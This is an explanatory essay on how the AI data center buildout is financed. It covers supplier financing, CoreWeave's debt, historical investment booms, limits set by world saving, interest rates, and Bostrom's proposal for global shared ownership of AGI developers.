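Many of the companies that sell computing to Anthropic also own part of it. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought $26 billion of private shares in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Amazon owns 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent. Amazon has also offered Anthropic a loan facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. When Anthropic spends this money on its investors' chips and data centers, the investors record sales they partly paid for, an arrangement known as circular financing.

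Anthropic's demand seems mostly real, though critics suspect that such deals make demand look larger than it is. The $26 billion is 3 percent of what Anthropic has promised to spend, and less than its customers pay it every six months. Suppliers in many industries, such as carmakers, lend to their customers because they know the product well and can resell it if the buyer defaults. A chip company that believes its customer will grow may also be making a good investment.

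An AI developer's failure would hurt each of its suppliers in several ways at once. At the IPO price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $159 billion. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose most of that, along with up to $110 billion of future sales, and would have to find new tenants for the data centers it had built for Anthropic. Moody's notes that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large share of the cloud companies' order backlogs. Those backlogs reassure lenders who buy the companies' bonds, so a lender holding bonds from several of them may be less diversified than it thinks.

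Supplier financing is growing. Nvidia announced a $500 billion financing plan earlier in 2026, and in October Broadcom was discussing up to $50 billion for OpenAI's chips, according to finanzen.at's *Broadcom Is Backing Anthropic and OpenAI With $92 Billion* (2026). If suppliers came to finance a third or half of purchases, critics would have a much stronger case about demand too.

### CoreWeave's debt

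CoreWeave shows how an AI company can get into trouble while demand is still rising. It buys chips with borrowed money, leases buildings for 15 years or more, and sells computing power to customers such as Microsoft and Meta under shorter contracts. It has to pay for a site before any customer arrives and keep paying after their contracts end. In a recent quarter its revenue more than doubled to nearly $2.6 billion, but its loss also more than doubled, to $626 million, largely because of interest.

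By October CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt. Insuring $100 of it against default recently cost around $12 a year, compared with $3 for Oracle and $1.40 for Nvidia. October's insurance prices implied a 60 percent chance of default, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. The real chance is probably lower, since insurers charge extra for taking on the risk. Nvidia has also promised that until April 2032 it will buy any computing CoreWeave can't sell, which would add to Nvidia's losses in a slump.

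The research firm Gartner expects over 80 percent of neoclouds to lose their independence. It estimates that data center operators' costs will total $8.5 trillion through 2030, while businesses and consumers will spend only $3.6 trillion on AI. Gartner may be too pessimistic, since revenue is hard to forecast in an industry where Anthropic's sales recently grew 13-fold in a year. But even if revenue is twice Gartner's forecast, a neocloud can fail because it can't wait for the money to arrive.

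A delay in revenue growth could hurt other borrowers too. Moody's warns that many private loans fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*. S&P generally assumes that the hyperscalers' revenue growth speeds up in 2028. If that faster growth came two years late, weaker borrowers would have to refinance when lenders were most doubtful.

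### Railways, fiber and chips

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was larger, relative to the size of the economy, than America's AI buildout. Railway investment peaked at about 7 percent of British GDP in 1847. The same share of American GDP today would be $2.2 trillion a year. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five hyperscalers' capex will reach 3.4 percent of GDP in 2027.

| | British railways, 1840s | American telecoms, around 2000 | AI, 2026 |
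|---|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly investment | About 7% of GDP | About 1.5% of GDP | 2.4% of GDP so far |
| Debt | Usually limited to a third of share capital | Heavy; WorldCom alone owed about $41 billion | $770 billion for five companies, plus $2.8 trillion of commitments |
| Life of the main asset | A century or more for the route | Decades for the fiber | Three to six years for the chips |

Shareholders provided most of the money for Britain's railways in the 1840s. They paid a small deposit for each share and owed the rest in installments, which let many commit to more than they could afford. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built many of the lines Parliament had approved. But Britain kept thousands of miles of track, much of which is still in use.

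Telecoms companies borrowed far more, some of it from their suppliers. The equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing in 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue, and lost heavily when those customers went bankrupt. Broadcom's two guarantees could come to about 80 percent of its annual revenue, though it would have chips to sell if it had to pay. The telecoms companies' fiber could also be resold. Most of it had lain unused, and later owners bought it for a fraction of its original cost and used it to offer cheap internet service for years.

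Chips won't stay useful for long after a crash. On Epoch AI's figures, about two-thirds of a data center's cost is computing hardware that could be obsolete within six years. The building, its other equipment and the power plants would still be useful. JPMorgan expects chips to take a growing share of the financing, with four times as much needed for them as for powered buildings by 2031.

The chips' short life also makes repaying the debt more urgent. A data center that opens five years early will need new chips by the time its customers arrive, and its owner will still owe money on the old ones, whereas a railway that opened ten years early could wait for passengers. This is why lenders to special-purpose companies want to be repaid within about five years, and why CoreWeave's 15-year leases worry them.

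On the other hand, a glut of chips can't last as long as a glut of fiber. Suppose every chip lasted exactly five years and every builder stopped ordering at the end of 2028, when Dylan Patel's figures imply about 180 gigawatts of capacity. Capacity would fall to 150 gigawatts by the end of 2030, 120 by the end of 2031, 70 by the end of 2032 and zero by the end of 2033. Anyone who still wanted to run AI would have to start buying chips again well before then.

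### Who takes the losses

Shareholders would lose the most. In August, JPMorgan counted $576 billion of outstanding bonds from AI and data center companies. If Anthropic's shares fell by half from their first-day close, its shareholders alone would lose about $650 billion, more than bondholders would lose if all those bonds became worthless. Many ordinary people would lose money through their pension funds, because large technology companies make up so much of the stock market.

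A loss on debt does more damage than an equal loss on shares. A pension saver whose shares fall is poorer but doesn't have to repay anyone, while a bank or fund that loses money on loans may have to stop lending to other businesses. The asset manager Carlyle estimates that private credit might have to finance about $1 trillion of AI computing, more than half of everything the private credit industry now manages. Insurers such as Athene still owe customers their promised pensions when an investment fails, so the insurer's owners take the loss first, and customers lose only if the insurer itself fails.

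The danger to the largest companies is less clear. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five hyperscalers risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. Moody's still considers the finances of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta among the strongest in the world. Both views can be right, because these four companies could stop ordering and live on their older businesses if they did so before their commitments grew too large. Oracle has less room for error than these four, and CoreWeave has almost none.

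### What happens to the computers

When a data center's owner goes bankrupt, the data center may change hands, but it rarely shuts down. A gigawatt of chips now rents for roughly ten times what its electricity costs, so rental prices could fall by around 90 percent before a new owner without the old debt had reason to turn the chips off. AI would become much cheaper to use for a few years, and researchers who can't afford large experiments now could run them.

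The most likely buyers would be companies that still had cash, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, so a crash would probably leave more of the world's computing with fewer owners. Governments might buy some too. Construction would slow sharply, because few companies would order new chips while used ones sold for a tenth of the price. ASML and the memory makers would have another reason not to expand, so when the old chips wore out, the next buildout would begin with too few factories.

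## How much could the world's capital markets supply, and at what interest rate?

Savings ultimately fund all the loans, leases and share sales behind the buildout. Households, companies and governments save a little over a quarter of world GDP, or about $33 trillion in 2026. The world invests the same amount, because output that nobody consumes ends up as buildings, machines or stocks of goods. A single country can invest more than it saves by borrowing abroad, but the world as a whole can't.

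The table spreads the capital cost of each level of the ladder over five or ten years and compares it with that $33 trillion. It uses a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt and leaves out replacement chips. Every row after the first is an extrapolation.

| Power for AI | Capital cost | Share of world saving, built over 5 years | Share of world saving, built over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | $44 billion | 0.03% | 0.01% |
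| 100 gigawatts | $4.4 trillion | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 terawatt | $44 trillion | 27% | 13% |
| 18 terawatts | $792 trillion | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 terawatts | $4,400 trillion | 27 times | 13 times |
| 6,000 terawatts | $264,000 trillion | 1,600 times | 800 times |

Perhaps $20 trillion of the $33 trillion a year replaces roads, houses and machines that wear out, which leaves about $13 trillion for adding to them. Building a terawatt in five years would take two-thirds of that $13 trillion each year.

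The cost of replacing chips sets a firmer limit. A terawatt of data centers needs about $6 trillion of new chips every year if chips last five years. If people put all their savings into data centers and stopped maintaining everything else, today's economy could maintain about 5 terawatts.

Britain's railway boom suggests a more realistic ceiling. Railway investment peaked at 7 percent of British GDP, and the same share of world GDP would be $8.8 trillion a year, enough for 200 gigawatts. Dylan Patel estimates that ASML's machines could also support 200 gigawatts of chips a year by 2030, so capital and chips might run short at about the same scale.

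Current plans are well below this. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the United States could add 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2032 at a cost of $8.2 trillion. The paper spreads this over eight years and gets 2.8 percent of American GDP a year, though over the forecast's seven years it would be 3.2 percent. By comparison, spending on American railroads averaged 2.4 percent of GDP between 1865 and 1890, and spending on electrification averaged 1.1 percent between 1905 and 1925. This buildout would take only about 3 percent of world saving.

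### Why wealth doesn't pay for new buildings

Household wealth is much larger, at $570 trillion, but selling those assets doesn't free workers or materials for the buildout. If a retired couple sells a $500,000 house to buy Alphabet's bonds, the buyer has to find $500,000, from their own savings or from a lender who collected other people's. The sale gives the world no more electricians or copper. Owners would free workers and materials only if they stopped maintaining their assets.

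Rising wealth can reduce saving. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 rose 80 percent between ChatGPT's release and late July 2026, and that Americans spend about 3 cents more for each extra dollar of stock wealth. Their saving rate is now near a historic low.

That matters because so much of the construction is in America. Dylan Patel estimates that 70 percent of new AI capacity is there. If America also gets 70 percent of the roughly $2 trillion of spending he expects in 2027, its share will be $1.4 trillion, about a quarter of what Americans save in a year. Much of the money will have to come from abroad or be diverted from other American projects.

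### How crowding out works

If Alphabet wants to borrow more than savers will lend at the present interest rate, it has to offer a slightly higher one. A pension fund then sells some government and mortgage bonds to buy Alphabet's, which lowers the price of the bonds it sells and raises their yield. The government and the next home buyer now have to pay more to borrow too. Higher rates lead some people to save more, but most of the adjustment comes from borrowers who cancel their plans. For example, a family decides not to build a house, and the electrician who would have wired it works on a data center instead.

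Paying cash doesn't avoid this. When Meta builds data centers instead of buying back shares, its shareholders no longer receive money they might have invested elsewhere. A central bank can't avoid it either. It can create money to hold interest rates down for a while, but that doesn't add electricians, so it mostly raises their wages and other prices.

Higher rates hurt buyers of long-lived assets most. If rates rise from 6 to 8.5 percent, the monthly payment on a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage rises 28 percent, from about $1,800 to $2,300. The annual cost of a chip paid off over five years rises only 7 percent. AI companies can therefore outbid home buyers even if both pay the same rate. For the same reason, higher rates make power plants harder to finance than the chips they supply.

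Lenders also charge for risk. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares in data center property companies used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about one for one with it, including with the part unrelated to AI. The shares are therefore less useful for spreading risk, so investors will want a higher return. He also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that outside financing will cover more than half of the $2.9 trillion hyperscalers need for new computing capacity between 2025 and 2028.

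### Could AI borrowing cause a debt crisis for governments?

In an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel said his firm expects $11 trillion of AI capital spending from 2024 to 2029, with $6 trillion from cash and $5 trillion from credit. He said Meta had recently borrowed at 5 to 6 percent and guessed that it would be willing to pay 8 percent by 2029, because the computers would earn much more than that. He thought everyone else's rates would then rise by about 2.5 percentage points too.

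Dwarkesh Patel worked out what higher rates would do to the US government, which spends about 20 percent of its tax revenue on interest. Much of its debt falls due within five years, so it would soon have to refinance it at the new rates. A rise of one percentage point would bring interest to 25 percent of revenue. A rise of five points would bring it to more than 40 percent, or more than 60 if the government also kept borrowing $2 trillion a year. Patel expects America to cope by taxing data centers, but he doesn't expect the same of countries like Pakistan and Nigeria, which have a lot of debt and little tax revenue. He cites a precedent from the early 1980s, which he credits to the economist Basil Halperin. The Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised rates to stop inflation, and some 40 countries defaulted over the decade.

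Borrowing five trillion dollars would raise interest rates by about 0.3 percentage points, well short of 2.5, if AI debt has the same effect as federal debt. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes rates rise by about 0.02 points when federal debt rises by 1 percent of GDP, and five trillion dollars is about 16 percent of American GDP. For a larger rise, investors would have to believe computing earns far more than anything else they could fund. Part of the interest Meta paid would also compensate lenders for the risks of AI, and a railway or a government wouldn't have to match that part.

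The best argument against a crisis is that growth makes debt easier to carry. A government's debt as a share of GDP changes each year by roughly

(interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + deficit before interest

If AI raises interest rates and growth by the same amount, the first term doesn't change. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of growth for 30 years would cut America's debt from about 120 percent of GDP to about 65 percent, assuming the same deficits before interest. Lenders would then see less risk of default, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in rates.

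This answer works for America only if the government can tax the growth. Taxes on wages and personal income bring in over 80 percent of federal revenue, and corporate taxes bring in less than 10 percent. Congress would therefore have to change the tax system if profits replaced wages.

A rise in the world's interest rate would strain a country that has to pay it without getting the growth. For a government with debt of 70 percent of GDP and taxes of 12 percent, a three-point rise would eventually cost 2.1 percent of GDP a year, more than a sixth of its revenue. Fixed-rate debt would delay the damage, unlike the floating-rate loans owed by many of the countries that defaulted in the 1980s. Still, defaults in poor countries look much more likely than an American one.

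### What the hyperscalers must believe

Wachter and Wachter use the hyperscalers' spending to estimate how productive the companies expect AI to be. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

output = z^(1 − α) × K^α

They set α, capital's share of output, at one-third. In most years AI productivity stays the same, but occasionally a boom multiplies it. Companies keep investing until another dollar of capital is expected to bring in just enough to cover its cost:

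α × (z ÷ K)^(1 − α) × Ω = r + δ

Here r is the return investors require (15 percent for AI), and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year (25 percent). A dollar of AI capital therefore has to produce 40 cents a year. Ω allows for a possible boom next year. If nobody expects one, Ω equals 1 and z ÷ K has to stay constant, so a company that wants twice as much capital must believe AI has become twice as productive.

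The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out capital, they owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 through 2027. In the model, this pays for a jump to a new level of capital in the first year and for upkeep in all four:

(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.69

So the spending makes sense if AI productivity has risen about 2.7-fold. With the companies' latest spending plans for 2026 and the $1.35 trillion that TrendForce's forecast implies for 2027, the same formula gives a 3.0-fold rise. But part of that increase comes from higher memory prices, which show up in the formula as higher productivity.

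The result measures what managers believe, and they could be wrong. Each company may also be building as if it will win most of the market, in which case their combined spending is too high. Wachter and Wachter test this possibility by treating each company as the only survivor. Even then, the required gain is large, ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

For the years after 2027, the paper assumes a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold boom in 2029 and again in 2030. That gives three scenarios, and the one with both booms is called "singularity".

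| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | GDP growth from AI by 2030 | AI's share of output | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The moderate scenario would hurt suppliers, even though the original boom was real, because investment would fall by 60 percent from the $1.09 trillion forecast for 2027. In the model, sensible companies can also build too much. A 50 percent chance of a boom justifies 78 percent more capital before anyone knows whether it will come, and if the boom doesn't come, about two-fifths of the capital is surplus.

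None of the scenarios gets far up the ladder. Wachter and Wachter convert the $12.8 trillion of capital in their singularity scenario into about 1,000 gigawatts, but they assume $12.5 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the cost of renting a gigawatt for one year. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the same capital would buy about 290 gigawatts.

The paper gives growth in the singularity scenario as about 40 percentage points in the introduction, but as 58 in the abstract and results. The 58 fits the model. AI made up 3.1 percent of output before the first boom, and three booms multiply that by 2.69³, or 19.5, to about 60 percent of the old GDP. The rest of the economy stays at 97 percent of the old GDP, so total output grows by 57 percent, within rounding of 58. The 40 may be a confusion with AI's 39 percent share of output.

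Its abstract reports a rise of about half a percentage point in the safe interest rate and about three points in the equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares. Both figures describe a distant limit in which AI has become the whole economy. With AI at its size in 2030, the safe rate rises by 0.2 to 0.55 points, depending on the scenario, and the premium by between almost nothing and 0.6 points.

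People who expect to be richer save less, which pushes the safe rate up, but it rises only a little because they are also unsure how rich they will be and want safe assets. The premium rises because shares in this economy pay best after a boom, when everyone is already rich and an extra dollar matters least.

Even the highest interest rates estimated would not stop the buildout, because raising a chip owner's required return from 7 to 10.5 percent adds only about a tenth to the annual cost of the chips.

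### How much would be worth investing?

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates how much the world ought to spend on AI, rather than how much capital markets could supply. GATE is a growth model in which more computing and better algorithms let AI do more of the tasks that people do now. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on chips and software. The planner chooses the path that maximizes a typical household's satisfaction from consumption over time, giving somewhat less weight to later years.

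With default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives $25 trillion, or 24 percent, for 2025. The five hyperscalers actually spent $381 billion that year. The planner spends so much because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value.

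Spending 24 percent of output would use up nearly all of the world's present saving. The planner can order households to consume less, but a real borrower has to pay them enough to agree. GATE has no interest rates, so we can't use it to estimate that payment.

The model does make rapid building expensive. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives this formula for ordinary capital:

cost = amount added + a × (amount added)² ÷ (2 × existing stock)

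Suppose the stock is 100 and a is 2 years. Adding 10 in one year then costs 11, and adding 100 costs 200. Epoch AI makes the penalty steeper for computing hardware, because producing many chips quickly raises the cost of each one. These penalties spread the buildout over more years and reduce how much hardware each dollar buys. The default run already includes them, and the recommended investment is still about $20 trillion.

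Uncertainty makes a bigger difference. When Potlogea and Ho assumed that the planner faces a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and that investors capture only part of the benefit of research, spending fell from 24 to 15 percent of output. That is still about 40 times what the hyperscalers spent.

Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh it against the harm AI might do. I put more weight on GATE's failures. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and it assumes AI can do physical work without robots. GATE gives good reason to think the possible rewards are enormous, but its estimate of how much to invest this year is poor.

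### Interest rates as evidence about AI

If investors expected such growth, long-term interest rates should already be high. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument first in a forum post and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save for then, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would have to offer both groups more. A simplified version of the standard formula is

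real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth − allowance for uncertainty

A real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and θ, as in Binder's formula for saving, is how quickly extra consumption loses value. If we ignore uncertainty and set impatience at 1 percent and θ at 1, the real rate is 3 percent when growth is 2 percent and 31 percent when growth is 30 percent.

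Chow and his colleagues concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either advanced AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was then about 1.5 percent. By May 2026 it was 2.7 percent, according to Wachter and Wachter.

Investors could be taking AI more seriously than that rise suggests. A bond's price averages its value across possible futures, and its payments are worth almost nothing to an owner who is dead or extremely rich. A 50 percent chance of such a future halves the price of a 30-year bond, which raises its yield by only 2.3 percentage points. If AI caused the whole 1.2-point increase since 2023, investors would be assigning such a future about a 30 percent chance. The real figure is probably much lower, because large government deficits also push rates up.

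Evidence from individual model releases points the other way. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

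In the simple theory, this means that each release made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which is a surprising response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as AI moving wealth to rich people, who save more of it, or making government debt safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields rise after releases of models that anyone can download and fall after releases of closed ones. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

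If these effects were all permanent, thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered long-term real yields by three points. Yields rose over the period, so either some of the effects were temporary or something stronger pushed rates up. The study is therefore better evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI than of how AI will affect interest rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth brings. If it brings more of the same goods, a future dollar matters less to people who expect to be richer, so they have less reason to save. If it brings new goods, such as a cure for aging, people might save more now to afford them. People who fear losing their jobs might also save more, though the Minneapolis Fed finds no sign that Americans are doing so.

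Traders who expect explosive growth also have little reason to correct the bond market. A bet against 30-year bonds pays off only if other investors change their minds, and buying Nvidia shares is a simpler way to profit. Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence against fast progress in AI.

In a February 2026 poll of economists by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, reported in Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), nearly 60 percent said AI would have a negligible effect on the neutral real rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. The real policy rate that forecasters expect in America has risen since January from about 0.7 percent to 1 percent, according to Haver Analytics. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, argues from the boom of the 1990s that real rates would be higher than they are if a lasting productivity boom were under way.

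### When could AI pay for its own growth?

AI companies would need no outside capital if their profits covered all their construction. How much profit that takes depends on how fast they want to grow. Suppose each gigawatt costs $30 billion for chips that last five years and $14 billion for everything else, which lasts much longer. If capacity grows at a steady rate g, the cash needed each year for every gigawatt already running is

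$30 billion × g ÷ (1 − (1 + g)⁻⁵) + $14 billion × g

The fraction is the capital recovery factor, with the growth rate in place of the interest rate. An owner who reinvests everything can grow at a rate equal to the equipment's rate of return.

| Growth in capacity per year | Cash needed per gigawatt running |
|---|---|
| 0% | $6 billion |
| 20% | $13 billion |
| 50% | $24 billion |
| 100% | $45 billion |

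A company that rents out computing for $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt could fund growth of 10 to 25 percent a year after paying for electricity. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If it was using about four gigawatts, its revenue was $17 billion per gigawatt. That would fund growth of about 30 percent a year if it owned its data centers and paid no salaries or taxes. Its capacity grew by more than 100 percent in 2026.

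The industry as a whole is further from covering the cost of its buildout with revenue. At $44 billion per gigawatt, Dylan Patel's forecasts imply spending of $2.2 trillion in 2027, $3.1 trillion in 2028 and about $4.2 trillion in 2029. He expects the developers to earn hundreds of billions in 2027. If they earn $400 billion that year and revenue then triples annually, it would reach $3.6 trillion in 2029 and $10.8 trillion in 2030, more than the cost of adding even 200 gigawatts. If revenue only doubled each year and additions stayed at 100 gigawatts, revenue would first exceed spending in 2031. Both dates are optimistic, because developers have other costs and customers would have to find trillions of dollars a year to pay them.

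Dwarkesh Patel thinks companies will keep borrowing anyway, since borrowing makes sense as long as a data center earns more than the interest. Reinvesting profits doesn't get around the limit on saving, because reinvested profits are saving too and still take workers and materials from other uses. But companies, rather than households, decide to do this saving. If customers paid AI companies $10 trillion a year and the companies reinvested most of it, world saving could rise by trillions without any household choosing to save more.

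The upper levels of the ladder would need an economy that grows much faster than today's, and interest rates would rise with growth. Dwarkesh Patel expects rates of tens of percent in the 2030s, because a saver who could own robot factories that double every year or two would not lend at 5 percent. AI companies could pay such rates, but most governments and home buyers could not. A developer that financed itself would not need to sell shares to outsiders, so other countries could find it harder to buy a stake in the companies they had most reason to fear.

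## Does shared investment make conflict among developers less likely?

Shared investment might make conflict less likely by giving investors in many countries a reason to oppose it. The buildout costs more than most developers earn, so they sell shares and borrow from these investors, who would lose money if a government bombed a developer's data centers or seized the company. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) uses this reasoning to propose that companies with shareholders all over the world should develop AGI.

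Each step of the argument can fail. Outside money doesn't have to be foreign, since American savers could supply much of it. A lot of it is also debt. A Japanese insurer that owns a developer's bonds loses if someone destroys the company, but unlike a shareholder, it gets only the promised interest if the company comes to dominate the world economy. Developers may also stop needing outside money. Anthropic, for example, doesn't expect to sell more shares soon, so foreigners can buy in only from existing owners who want to sell.

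For shared investment to make conflict less likely, governments also have to care about their investors' losses. Russia held about $300 billion of reserves in Western countries when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and those countries froze the money within days. Russia's leaders may not have expected to lose that much, but the risk of a large financial loss didn't stop them.

### Can anyone hide a project this large?

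The size of the buildout might also reduce the risk of conflict by making secrecy impossible. A government that can see what its rivals are building has less reason to assume the worst. Outsiders already follow construction closely. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) counts 27 gas turbines at SpaceX's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, in February 2026 and 69 in July. Public companies also have to tell investors how much they have promised to spend, and with whom.

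Large projects have stayed secret before. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, yet Harry Truman knew nothing about it as vice president. Soviet spies did learn a good deal about it. Satellites would make a large data center project harder to hide now, especially because of the heat it would give off.

But satellites can't show what the computers are doing. A data center used to answer customers' questions looks the same from above as one used to design weapons, and a developer can improve its algorithms without constructing a new building. Visibility should therefore reduce the fear of hidden data centers much more than the fear of what happens inside the known ones. It also shows a rival where to aim an attack.

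### What Bostrom proposes

The proposal has five elements. People and governments around the world, including those the host country regards as rivals, could buy shares in the developers. The host government would limit its own ability to expropriate the companies, meaning to take them or their profits without fair payment. The companies would have stricter internal governance than ordinary corporations, such as more frequent board meetings. The host government would set the rules for responsible development, and might even become a partner. Countries would then add whatever international agreements they could reach.

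There could be several such companies, which would be close to the present system, or just one. If there were only one, the host government would help its chosen company get far ahead by subsidizing it, restricting competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. A single developer could pause for safety tests without losing its lead, but it would also have a dangerous amount of power. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions.

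Bostrom expects wide shareholding to reduce the motive to fight for several reasons. Property law is old and familiar, so investors may trust it more than a new institution. Powerful people who own shares have a personal reason to oppose nationalization. Multinationals building in unstable countries bring in prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason. A foreign government could also buy a share of the profits instead of racing against the developer or sabotaging it. He mentions capping any one country's share at perhaps 20 percent.

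He compares this with three historical models. A new Manhattan Project, run by the American government, would need enormous public funding and exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. A version of CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together, would be fairer and might be more acceptable to other great powers. But secrets would be hard to protect with staff from many countries, and he doubts it could keep up with companies.

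Intelsat, a consortium of governments founded in 1964 that built a global satellite network, is the closest to Bostrom's own model. Members received profits and voted roughly in proportion to what they had invested. Bostrom allows that governments might find such a body more dignified than an American company, and that its profits might escape American taxes. He still prefers companies because they already exist, while treaties take years, and because private owners would resist a seizure. None of these models prevents competition by itself, and the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by founding Intersputnik.

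Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively prefers the Intelsat model. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and eight allies would share 15 percent of the equity. Another 10 percent would go free to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, with half divided equally and half by population. These shares would pay countries to stay out of the race, whereas under Bostrom's plan a country could buy shares and race anyway. But the payment looks small, since China would get about 0.9 percent of the equity if every country qualified.

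### Three objections

The most serious objection is that the host government might take the shareholders' money. Defense contractors protect themselves by spreading factories across many political districts, but AI developers employ few people, may get the blame for mass layoffs and could become extremely rich, which would make them a tempting target. Bostrom suggests several safeguards in response. Governments could make pledges or sign treaties. Developers could keep some data centers and models abroad. They could also give cryptographic keys to several countries, so that American data centers would shut down unless enough of those countries kept sending approval.

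These safeguards are weakest when they matter most, which is when a government believes AGI is months away. Such a government would find it easy to break a pledge and would be unlikely to let foreigners switch off computers that its army relied on. Models stored abroad are also easier to steal. The better part of Bostrom's reply is that an American president would find it politically harder to seize a company in which millions of voters and most large pension funds owned shares. That protects shareholders as a group, but the president could still single out the Chinese ones.

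Another objection is that poor countries would own almost nothing. Bostrom answers by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality and range from 0 when everyone owns the same amount to nearly 1 when one person owns everything. He puts the coefficient for the world's stock ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. The coefficient for AGI ownership would be 0.96 if all Americans owned equal shares and nobody else owned any. He adds that charities and governments could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and that many countries could tax the profits.

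The comparison is correct but sets a low standard, since the alternative gives foreigners nothing. A farmer in Niger would fare about the same under either plan. This is more a problem of fairness than of peace, because most states that could attack a developer are rich enough to buy shares.

The third objection is that shares don't bring control. Bostrom would sell voting shares abroad, and he points out that foreign governments could also regulate products on their own territory or, as a last resort, seize data centers there. But even a large stake might carry little voting power. In his own example, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have 1,000. If special shares made up 1 percent of the total, they would carry 91 percent of the votes. A country that owned 20 percent of the company in ordinary shares would have less than 2 percent of the votes.

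Even real voting power would not remove the military worry, because the American government could still ban the company from selling its best systems abroad. Bostrom accepts that China might build its own AGI for this reason, even if it owned a large share of the American company and trusted the United States to respect its property. He claims only that China would feel less urgency than if it were shut out completely.

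### How large a stake would prevent an attack?

Suppose a rival government is deciding whether to attack the leading developer. If the developer succeeds, its shares will be worth V in total, and the rival will lose markets and security worth L. The rival owns a fraction s of the shares. An attack would cost the rival C, including any retaliation, and would stop the developer and make the shares worthless with probability p. If the attack fails, the rival keeps its shares.

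Without an attack, the rival expects sV − L. With one, it expects (1 − p)(sV − L) − C. Peace is at least as good for it when

s ≥ (L − C ÷ p) ÷ V

As an illustration, let V be $10 trillion, L $3 trillion and C $0.5 trillion, and give the attack a 50 percent chance:

(3 − 0.5 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 10 = 20 percent

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
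| The attack costs twice as much | 10% |
| The attack has a 90 percent chance of success | 24% |
| The developer's success would cost the rival $5 trillion | 40% |
| The rival expects to receive only half of what its shares are worth | 40% |
| The rival forfeits its shares if it attacks | 10% |

The last two rows change the stake needed in opposite directions. If the United States can confiscate the rival's shares after an attack, a smaller stake is enough to prevent one. But it could then confiscate them at other times too, so the rival will trust the shares less. With both changes, the stake needed is back at 20 percent.

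Raising the cost of an attack works as well as selling shares. In this example, a rival that owned no shares would still have no reason to attack if doing so cost it $1.5 trillion. Better air defenses, stronger computer security and a credible threat of retaliation could all raise that cost without anyone's consent.

China could afford a 20 percent stake in Anthropic today. At the IPO price, it would cost about $300 billion, roughly a tenth of China's foreign exchange reserves. But China would need similar stakes in OpenAI and Google, because nobody knows which developer will lead.

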